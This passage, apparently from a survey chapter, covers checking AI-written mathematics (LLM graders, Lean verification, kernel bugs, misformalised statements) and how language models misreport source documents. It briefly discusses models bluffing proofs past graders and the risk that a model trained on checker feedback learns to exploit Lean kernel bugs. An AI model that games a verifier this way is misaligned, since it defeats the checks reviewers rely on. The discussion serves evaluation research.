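Of all the proofs, 32.3% were flawed. The share was roughly half that among the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed, and about the same among those Llama 4 Maverick passed.

Of the seven graders, DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed flawed proofs, but it also failed 12.3% of the good ones. A developer who checked only the overall pass rate would have thought it the best grader, even though it disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five.

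The models were most lenient in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did. In complex analysis, some models were harsher than the experts, requiring proofs to spell out routine steps that the experts let them skip. The faulty derivation in the counting problem has every part a grader would expect (two counts, an overlap and a subtraction), so the grader has to test the rule on an actual number, such as 30, to catch the mistake.

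These graders are several generations old, so their error rates may not apply to current ones. The rates still give a realistic value for $a$, the probability that a grader accepts an invalid proof, in the earlier formula for bluffing. If $a$ is 38%, a system with a 5% chance of producing a valid proof has a 41% chance of having its proof accepted.

### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Nobody has to judge the steps of a formal proof. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The faulty derivation would fail at the claim that every number divisible by 6 and 10 is divisible by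 60, because the claim is false and has no proof.

The argument that a computer-checked proof settles the matter has three premises:

1. Every step is valid.
2. The formal statement is the one the reader has in mind.
3. The definitions in the statement mean what the reader thinks they mean.

If all three are true, so is the theorem. The leading success is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

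The evidence that the steps are valid is unusually thorough. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound.

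The statement was also in good order. In Mathlib it says, in effect,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\neq 1,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\;\Longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, while Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Few computer-checked results have this much support for all three premises.

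### Placeholders and bugs in the kernel

A Lean file can compile even when a proof is incomplete, because Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs by one model because they relied on such a placeholder. These gaps are easy to find, since Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

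A bug in the kernel is more serious. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for turning one whole number into another. The file contained no placeholder. It exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and anything can be proved from a false statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The September release notes from Lean (2026) describe three more such bugs, since fixed, which an OpenAI researcher had found with the company's internal models.

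DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that independent checkers miss the same errors as Lean, and cite nanoda, a separately written checker that also accepted the Collatz file. Lean's July release notes (2026) contradict this account. Nanoda's bug was unrelated to the kernel's and already fixed in its latest version, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Still, DeMillo and Lipton have a point about shared errors, because nanoda did accept one of the false proofs that led to the September fixes.

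All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary mistake like the 60 would not trigger one. But a model trained to get proofs past the checker might learn to exploit one. This is a good reason to run several checkers on AI-written proofs, as the community did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and every $n \geq 3$. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This error would do little harm, because Lean would accept no proof of the statement, but a misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous.

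A Lean file may also contain no mistakes and still prove something other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

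Even when the formal theorem is the right one, Lean may have checked a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \geq -1$. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors.

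The same thing could happen with the counting problem. Suppose someone uses the derivation that ends in 250 to claim that *at most* 250 of the integers are divisible by 6 or by 10. The claim is true, since the actual number is 233. A Lean proof could test all thousand integers, and it would compile even though the written derivation still contained the incorrect 60.

Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof shows that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order $m$ using derivatives of the input up to order $m+4$. The closest Lean result needs derivatives up to order $m+5$, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code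 establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound elsewhere would be relying on a result that Lean had not checked.

They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given program ever stops (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but two careful people can still agree on what one lemma means.

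### Whether the definitions mean what readers think

In January 2026, the AI system AlphaProof quickly proved an inequality for a number theory project, but it was not the intended inequality, as Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. The formal statement used whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and $n^{3/2}$ became $n$, although every symbol looked right to someone used to ordinary notation.

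A similar mistake is possible in the counting problem. In Lean, `range 1000` means the numbers from 0 to 999. Using it to formalise the problem would include 0, which is divisible by every integer, and leave out 1000, which is divisible by 10. The two errors cancel, so Lean would still certify the correct answer, 233. For the integers from 1 to 1003, the same misreading gives 235 instead of the correct 234.

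Checking the definitions is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, counted 20.6 megabytes of proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements for the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. But the statements introduce 218 new definitions, many for notions that already have a standard meaning, and a reader has to compare each of those with the standard one. Few people know both Lean and the relevant field well enough to make these comparisons.

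Kallel and El Louadi argue that software cannot, even in principle, check that a formal statement matches an informal question, because a program would first need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. The argument shows that a person has to judge the match at some point, but other evidence can support that judgement. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions alone took about 5,600 lines, and Xena knows of nobody who has carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition had left a group out, the statement would be false and have no proof. But a definition that was too broad could go unnoticed, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

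### Correctness without understanding

Even if all three premises hold, DeMillo and Lipton question what use the proof is if nobody can read it. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and simplifying its proof and reusing its ideas. An unreadable proof cannot go through that process. In their view, it conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and so fails to work as a proof. They add that human attention is limited, so publishing hundreds of such proofs at once makes the valuable ones harder to find.

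The Lean proof that tests all thousand integers is a small example of what worries them. It shows beyond reasonable doubt that the answer is 233. But a student who has only this proof won't know why the overlap is 33, or how to solve the same problem for 4 and 10.

One reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can provide one without the other. Hales, who wrote before DeMillo and Lipton's paper appeared, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. The physics paper *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) also separates the two, saying that machine checking can give exceptionally strong assurance that a theorem follows from its assumptions without explaining why the result is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis but left its new ideas to be explained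 later.

A single bit can also be very valuable. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". As DeMillo and Lipton point out, these theorems are valid whether or not the hypothesis holds, but nobody could rely on the theorems' conclusions until somebody had proved it. The reply succeeds on this point, although it doesn't answer the complaint about limited attention.

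The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a position between the two in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority, and would claim to *know* a result only after studying the proof. By that standard, very few mathematicians know that the classification of finite simple groups is correct, because the human proof is about 15,000 pages long and most people who use the theorem have always taken it on trust.

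## When a document supports a claim

A document *supports* a claim if a careful reader could state or infer the claim from the document alone. Lean can check a proof mechanically because the statement and the rules of inference are both formal, but a returns policy is ordinary prose, so someone has to read it and judge whether it supports a claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a test that people can apply without training in logic. The reader puts "according to the document" in front of the claim and asks whether the result is accurate. A claim fails if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context, or changes even a slight detail.

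Before applying the test, the reader has to write the claim out in full. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return a printer I've opened?" and a model replies, "Yes, within 30 days." Nobody can check that reply without the question. The full claim is that the customer can return an opened printer within 30 days, and the policy has to support that claim.

The test measures source faithfulness and not factuality, so Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

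### Contradiction, addition and wrong location

A *contradiction* is a claim that conflicts with the text. An *unsupported addition* is a claim that the text neither supports nor rules out. *Misattribution* means crediting a document with content it does not contain, or citing the wrong place in the document for content it does contain.

Many papers use an older pair of terms from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the document, and an *extrinsic* one brings in material that is not there. These terms resemble contradiction and addition, but they sort errors by where the material came from. For example, one model, summarising an article about the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The error is intrinsic because Khan's name and the office were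 both in the article, even though the article neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim that he had held the office.

Some later work, including *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses "intrinsic" more narrowly, for output that contradicts the source. Anyone comparing rates of intrinsic hallucination across papers has to check which meaning each one uses.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define the boundaries formally. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ knowledge of the outside world and $s$ the claim, and let $\models$ mean "logically implies". Then:

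- $D \models s$: the document supports the claim.
- $D \models \neg s$: the document contradicts it.
- $D \not\models s$ but $E \cup D \models s$: the claim is "out-dependent", meaning that it follows from the document only with outside knowledge.
- None of these holds: the claim is fabricated.

A summary of a golf article shows why the out-dependent class is useful. The article reported that Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, but other readers would have to look up what a green jacket is and might reasonably mark the claim as unsupported. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled were out-dependent, compared with about 15% that were fabricated or contradicted the document. An evaluator who counts out-dependent sentences as errors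 will report a much higher error rate than one who does not.

### Six claims about the equipment policy

The equipment shop's policy allows returns of unopened equipment within 30 days and discretionary exchanges of opened equipment within 14, and it excludes custom orders. Here are six claims that a model might make about it:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opened items can be returned within 30 days. | Contradiction | The 30-day return is only for unopened equipment. |
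| Opened items will be exchanged within 14 days. | Contradiction | The manager may refuse. |
| Refunds are paid within five days. | Unsupported addition | The policy has no clause on when refunds are paid. |
| The policy recognises a legal right of return. | Unsupported addition | The policy does not mention the law. |
| Section 4 excludes custom orders. | Wrong location | The exclusion is there, but the policy has no numbered sections. |
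| An unopened custom chair cannot be returned. | Supported | The chair is a custom order. |

The claim that customers can return opened items contradicts the policy, because the word "unopened" would have no purpose if the shop took back opened equipment on the same terms. Ding and colleagues treat such inferences from ordinary language use as part of the document. A logician could object that the policy never states that customers *cannot* return opened items, so the claim might be an addition and not a contradiction, but the policy wouldn't support it in either case.

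A shop assistant who has never seen the manager refuse an exchange might defend "will be exchanged" as a prediction. The prediction could be good, but the evidence for it would be the assistant's experience, not the policy. A customer would probably read the sentence as a promise, which conflicts with the manager's discretion.

Many policies contain a five-day refund clause, so few readers would notice that this one doesn't. An employee who knows that the shop does pay within five days might even insist that the claim is correct. If there were reliable evidence of that practice, the claim would be out-dependent rather than fabricated under the scheme of Ding and colleagues, but the policy would still not support it.

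The model's claim that the policy recognises a legal right of return is unsupported, because none of the policy's three sentences mentions such a right. Customers may still have one, since consumer law in many countries lets people who buy online cancel an order whatever the shop's own policy, but the claim is about the policy's contents.

The invented section number fails the definition used by Rashkin and colleagues, which requires the system to identify a part of the source that supports the claim. Some readers would forgive the error because the exclusion itself is real, but a customer who can't find section 4 may decide that the exclusion doesn't exist, or that the shop has withheld three other sections. The citation would be correct if the policy came from a staff handbook in which it was section 4, so an evaluator needs the same document that the model had.

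The claim about the custom chair is the only one of the six that is supported, and even it is open to dispute. "Custom orders are excluded" follows the sentence on exchanges, so a customer could argue that it excludes custom orders only from exchanges. Ding and colleagues label a claim "ambiguous" when different readings lead to different verdicts, and they record every plausible verdict. The broader reading is more natural here because the exclusion is a separate sentence with no qualification. A lawyer might add that "cannot be returned" is too strong if the chair arrives broken, so "the policy excludes it" would be safer.

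### Silence and merged clauses

The policy does not mention receipts. A model that tells a customer "no receipt is needed" treats that omission as permission, when the document supports only the statement that it doesn't mention them. The policy doesn't mention sale items either, but a model can give a definite answer about an unopened printer bought in a sale, because it is still unopened equipment and the general rule covers it. A general rule can settle a case the document never names, but it can't show that the shop has no further conditions, such as requiring a receipt.

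A model can also merge two clauses of the policy into one sentence, such as "Unopened equipment may be exchanged within 30 days at the manager's discretion." Every phrase comes from the policy, so a reader who skims for familiar wording could miss the errors. The merged sentence changes a return into an exchange and makes it depend on the manager's approval, which the policy does not require.

Ding and colleagues found a summary that wrongly combined two facts from a golf article. Camilo Villegas hit two of the day's five holes-in-one, and the five together equalled a record from 2002. According to the summary, Villegas tied the record with his two. Rashkin and colleagues asked people to judge whole summaries because a model can combine two supported phrases into an unsupported claim.

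### Claims that go beyond paraphrase

Someone who is willing to infer that the chair can't go back has to decide which other inferences to allow. Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic. If a document gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. They are less sure about the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. A document lists three films of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The total of 558 minutes is correct, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

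Even trained readers disagree about such cases. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on support 89% of the time, both for summaries of news articles and for answers in a conversation. For the answers, however, annotators agreed with a pair of experts only 78% of the time. The experts were usually stricter. In one case, the question was about John Adams and the supporting sentence named only "adams". The annotators accepted that this was the same man, but the experts did not.

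Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) grade inferences in more detail in *CogniBench*. They separate factual statements, which restate the source, from "cognitive" ones, which infer, explain or evaluate. They compare cognitive statements to circumstantial evidence in court, such as testimony about passengers with wet umbrellas, from which a judge can infer that it rained. Testimony from a witness who saw the rain would be direct evidence. Annotators ask in order whether a statement is reasonable to believe, whether the source supports it, and whether it is the only reasonable conclusion, stopping at the first "no". The examples in this table apply the grades to the equipment policy.

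| Grade | Tests passed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | None | The policy gives customers a reason to open the box early. |
| Speculative | Reasonable | The shop excludes custom orders because it cannot resell them. |
| Reliable | Reasonable, supported | The policy is much less generous about opened equipment. |
| Unequivocal | All three | Opening the box can cost a customer the chance to return an item. |

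The explanation about resale may well be true, but the policy gives no reasons. The shorter period and the manager's discretion support "much less generous", although "much" is a matter of opinion. Tang and colleagues suggest that a fictional character in a chat app must pass only the first test, a general assistant must pass the first two, and a system that gives medical or legal judgements must pass all three.

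Asking the questions in order also made annotators more consistent. They agreed on 96.19% of statements this way, compared with 91.51% when they picked a grade directly, which cuts disagreements by more than half. But a grade that annotators agree on can still be wrong. For example, the model stated that a shop's rule of admitting only people over 21 or those accompanied by an adult over 25 "helps prevent underage customers from accessing their products". The annotators graded this unequivocal because it is plainly the rule's purpose. But "helps prevent" describes the rule's effect, and the text has no evidence about that.

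The benchmark has 2,516 labelled sentences from conversations about Wikipedia passages, most of them written by GPT-4. Tang and colleagues found that 13.9% of factual statements lacked support, compared with 64.8% of cognitive ones. Of all cognitive statements, 62.2% were speculative and 2.6% were misleading. One speculative statement, from a conversation about a retired player, was that leaving professional football can be hard for players. An error rate for inferences means little unless the evaluator specifies the standard, because about two thirds of the model's inferences failed by the standard for a general assistant and about one in forty failed by the standard for a fictional character.

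### True statements the document does not support

When a user asks what a document contains, even a true statement is a contextual hallucination if the document does not support it. The claim about the legal right of return, for example, would still be one in a country that has such a right.

One objection is that users want the truth. A customer who asks about the returns policy probably cares more about whether the shop will take back a printer than about the text. Maynez and colleagues themselves argued that additions are acceptable in a summary if they are true and make it better. People also add things when they write summaries. Journalists wrote opening sentences to introduce each of 500 sampled BBC articles, and 76.9% of those sentences contained something that the rest of the article did not support. One of them correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, as did one model,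 although the rest of the article did not give the year.

The objection shows that an unsupported addition isn't always a fault. The journalists weren't claiming to report only what the rest of the article contained, and including the year did their readers no harm. But a summary doesn't normally mark which parts come from the document, so the reader has to trust every addition as much as the source. In the 2020 study, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so their additions are probably true more often. That would make unsupported additions less risky, but the reader would still be mistaken about what the document contains.

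Sometimes the document's mistake is exactly what the user needs to know. Li and colleagues describe a student who calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the student's work calls Confucius a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. Its description is correct, but a teacher who relied on the summary would think the student had got this right. If a shop's policy gave customers less time than the law requires, a model that silently substituted the legal period would hide the problem from the manager who had to fix it.

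### When the document is incomplete, inconsistent or wrong

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, tested whether models stick to a document in difficult cases. The benchmark has about 4,900 questions, each with a passage that a language model had altered or written in one of three ways:

- In an *unanswerable* context, the answer is missing. One passage gives figures for how people in Dallas commuted in 2015, and the question is whether more of them shared cars or took public transport in 2009.
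- In an *inconsistent* context, two documents give different answers. One calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker, and the other calls it William Shakespeare.
- In a *counterfactual* context, the passage contradicts common knowledge. One presents evidence that wood is magnetic, and the question is why a branch floats.

The researchers told the models to use only the passage, and to answer "unknown" in the unanswerable cases and "conflict" in the inconsistent ones. The 18 models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on unanswerable questions, getting about 63% correct. It also recognised 94% of the conflicts, while models in the Phi-3 family recognised about 6% on average.

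The counterfactual passages are the closest to the Confucius example. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly and ranked first of 18 models. With a passage that supported a wrong answer, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time and fell to 17th, while people gave the passage's answer 95% of the time on a sample. GPT-4o had trouble setting its knowledge aside, but not every knowledgeable model did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third without the passages and second with them.

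GPT-4o's answer that wood floats because it is buoyant is true, and it is an error only because the instruction said to use the passage. Some readers will feel that the answer was right, since the question is about branches and does not mention the passage. In Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination, the instruction sets the conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence. The instruction also asked for the exact answer alone, which discouraged a model from giving the passage's explanation and adding that it is false.

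Extra instructions can also lower accuracy. When Ming and colleagues told models to look for conflicts in passages that had none, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### Silent correction

Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other, so their scheme does not cover documents that contain mistakes. To study such documents, Li and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones, and asked models to summarise the altered texts. They counted a summary as a silent correction if it contained the original name and not the altered one.

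The table gives the results for one method of altering names, which used an older language model to find a replacement with a similar meaning. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes cases where the summary mentioned neither name.

| Model | Silently corrected, share of all altered names | Silently corrected, share of names mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 1.88% | 6% |
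| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.78% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 5.35% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 7.65% | 41% |

Larger models generally corrected more often, although the small reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate of all. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more knowledge and so are more likely to favor it over the source. The rates in the middle column look low mainly because a short summary leaves out most names. When GPT-4o did mention an altered name in some form, it silently restored the original about a third of the time.

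The size of the effect depends on how the names were altered. When GPT-4o generated plausible replacements of the same type, its rate of silent correction fell to 2.11% of all altered names, or about 10% of those mentioned. The other method reduced names of several words to a single token, so some of its replacements may have looked like errors that a careful editor would fix.

When summarizing, GPT-4o silently corrected 11.81% of altered names in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last. Much of this gap arises because summaries mention early names more often. When GPT-4o had to rephrase the whole text, the rates were 17.98% and 13.67%, and they are almost equal if names it left out are excluded.

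One added instruction roughly halved the rate of silent corrections for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It began "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and told the model not to use its internal knowledge. GPT-4o received a similar instruction in FaithEval but still departed from more than half of the counterfactual passages.

### Reporting the document and marking the correction

The model can report what the document states and then add any correction as its own. For the student's essay, it could write that the student describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but that Confucius was Chinese and lived more than two thousand years earlier. For the shop's policy, it could write that the policy does not mention legal rights, but that consumer law may give the customer some.

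An automatic test must recognise this kind of answer. Li and colleagues put summaries that contain both the original and the altered name in a separate class, which includes open corrections such as "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain". The class also includes summaries that merge separate facts. In their example, a text states that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in a film and that Brad Pitt won an award that year, and the model writes that both men starred in an award-winning film. Counting names can't separate corrections from mergers, so someone has to read the sentence.

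Marked corrections make answers longer and don't suit every task. A program that extracts return periods from a thousand policies may have room for one number per policy, and that number should be the one in the text. A reader who asks where Sherlock Holmes lives doesn't need a reminder that he is fictional.

The model's correction can also be wrong, for instance because the document reports something that happened after the model's training. If the model changes the text silently, the user gets an outdated fact that appears to come from a current document. Marking the change as the model's own lets the user see the document's version too and check which is right.

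## How models come to misreport a document they were given

In the opening example, the model had a three-sentence returns policy in its context window and still replied that customers can return any equipment within 30 days. A reply like this could have several causes. The model may have reproduced a typical policy from memory or missed the relevant passage in a longer file, or the file may never have reached it. The wording of the question may have made a yes more likely, or the customer may have asked about something the policy doesn't cover.

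Some researchers study these causes by looking for other differences between accurate and inaccurate outputs, which can reveal only a correlation. Others change the document, the question or part of the model's computation, keep the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. These interventions give much better evidence of a cause, provided that the researchers measure misreporting and not just something related to it.

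### Remembered policies against the text

A model trained on thousands of returns policies can write a plausible one without being given this shop's policy. It might well include a 30-day return period, because 30 days is so common. The restriction to unopened equipment is less predictable, so the model has to get it from the document.

Current language models, called transformers, process text in a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. *Attention* carries information from earlier tokens, including those of the document, to the position where the model is about to write. It consists of many *heads*, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. The *feed-forward network* works on one position at a time and holds much of what the model learned in training. Both parts add their output to a running representation, so after layer $l$ it is

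$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v^{(l)}_{\text{attention}} + v^{(l)}_{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

For the returns policy, attention has to bring in "unopened" while the feed-forward networks add what such policies usually contain.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured how much a model attends to the supplied text compared with its own output. For each head, they computed a lookback ratio,

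$$LR = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})},$$

where $A(\text{context})$ is the average attention weight on a token of the supplied text and $A(\text{new})$ is the average on a token that the model has already written. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a 30-token policy and 40% on the 10 tokens written so far. The averages are 2% and 4%, so the ratio is only a third, even though most of the attention is on the policy.

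A simple classifier combined the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which parts of an answer were hallucinated. Trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it had an AUC of 85% when the researchers marked out the passages to judge, but only 66% when it had to judge every run of eight tokens. When Chuang and colleagues used the classifier to choose among several continuations written by the model, the share of accurate summaries in one dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. This method doesn't change the model's attention, so the improvement doesn't show that low ratios cause errors. A difficult passage could both lower the ratio and cause the error.

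Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied the attention heads and feed-forward networks in the same Llama model. Their context score measures how closely the model's output resembles the document tokens that a head weights most heavily. Their knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction of the next token. In hallucinated answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower context scores on average, and the later feed-forward networks had higher knowledge scores. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be *copying heads*, which carry earlier tokens forward for the model to repeat. Sun and colleagues concluded that attention usually reached the right passage, but that the model lost the information before it wrote the answer.

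Sun and colleagues then added noise to the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward networks they had linked to hallucination. These changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than similar changes elsewhere in the model did. This shows that these parts matter for accurate answers, but the model could just as easily have become more likely to refuse to answer as to invent a clause. There is more direct evidence from the opposite change, since strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward networks at suspicious points made the model hallucinate somewhat less, according to GPT-4o's evaluation.

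Stored knowledge also seems to help in some cases. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents and cite a source for each claim. About 31% of the smaller model's citations and 19% of the larger one's pointed to a document that did not support the claim. In both models, the feed-forward networks contributed more strongly to correct citations than to wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge can corroborate what the model reads. Their measure captures only the size of the contribution, not its content, and the comparison is again a correlation. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that a larger contribution from stored knowledge means more misreporting. The ReDeEP scores, which are based on such a rule, did little better than chance on the larger model's citations,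 with AUCs of 54% to 61%.

### Interventions on the contest between context and memory

The best evidence on how context can keep a model from answering from memory comes from models that process both text and images. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) checked that such models knew a fact about a celebrity, building or artwork, then gave them a false statement that contradicted it. They then asked the models about the subject, either naming it or showing a picture of it. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory in 2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83% when it showed a picture.

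To find out why, the researchers stopped the tokens of the building's name from attending to the false statement, and the models' preference shifted strongly towards memory. Also restoring the feed-forward networks' original outputs removed most of that shift. So attention to the context normally works partly by suppressing recall. With a picture, the model takes longer to identify the building, and by then recall is already under way. The gap varied a lot by model and by question, and Gemma-3-27B barely showed it.

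The wording of a document also affects whether a model relies on it or on memory. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told models either that the grass is definitely purple or that an unverified rumour says it is. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the claim in about 90% of the confident versions and 14% of the rumours. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracks this difference in authority, then swapped the values along it between matching prompts. The swap reproduced 68% of the difference in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

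Shih and colleagues also found a signal that is easy to detect but has little effect on which source the model chooses. When they switched to questions about states and countries, a direction learned from the activations on one set separated high from low authority almost perfectly on the other. Yet changing the activations along that direction in any single layer shifted the choice of source by less than 4 percentage points, whereas the wording shifted it by 45 to 49 points. The lookback ratio and the FACTUM scores may likewise be useful for detecting errors even if changing them would prevent none.

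Models differ in how often they answer from memory instead of from the document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models answered from memory more often, as GPT-4o did with the false science passages in FaithEval. Post-training lowered the rate of answers from memory by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 in one version of Ministral-3. When a fluent passage supported the false claim, every model became more likely to follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source 94% to 100% of the time.

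Models therefore usually follow a document that plainly contradicts what they know. But the returns policy doesn't contradict general knowledge in this way. The model kept the 30 days but dropped a qualification, an error none of these experiments tests for. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a closer case, using internal features that become active around unsupported text. Changing the features that became active before such text changed what the model wrote, which shows that they have a causal role. But a feature linked to invented opening hours and ratings, which resemble a standard refund clause, typically became active only once the model was already writing the false detail.

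### The passage is cut off

A model cannot use a sentence outside its context window, even if it always gives the document priority. In a long staff handbook, for example, a search may miss the sentence, and truncating the file can remove it.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, measured how much it matters which text the system cuts from a prompt. In the BABILong test, a few facts about who went where or picked up what are scattered through the text of old books, and the model has to answer a question about them. Arjmandi shortened each prompt to about a quarter of its length in two ways. One cut the middle regardless of content, and the other removed only irrelevant text.

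| Model | Correct with full text | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 31% | 95% |

The contrast is large, even though a quarter of the prompts had no irrelevant text and the second method therefore left them whole. The first method kept the facts in fewer than 1% of cases, so GPT-5.5 did badly because the text it needed was gone, rather than because the prompt was shorter. The two smaller models did better on the shortened prompts than on the full ones, so the surrounding books had made the task harder for them.

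Because this is an intervention, it shows that blind cutting causes wrong answers. It doesn't show how many of those answers were invented, because a wrong location and an admission that the text contains no answer both score zero. Keeping the relevant text also doesn't always prevent a drop in score. On another test, in which a model must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet 4.6 still lost 11 points when Arjmandi removed only irrelevant turns.

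### The passage is in the window but has little effect

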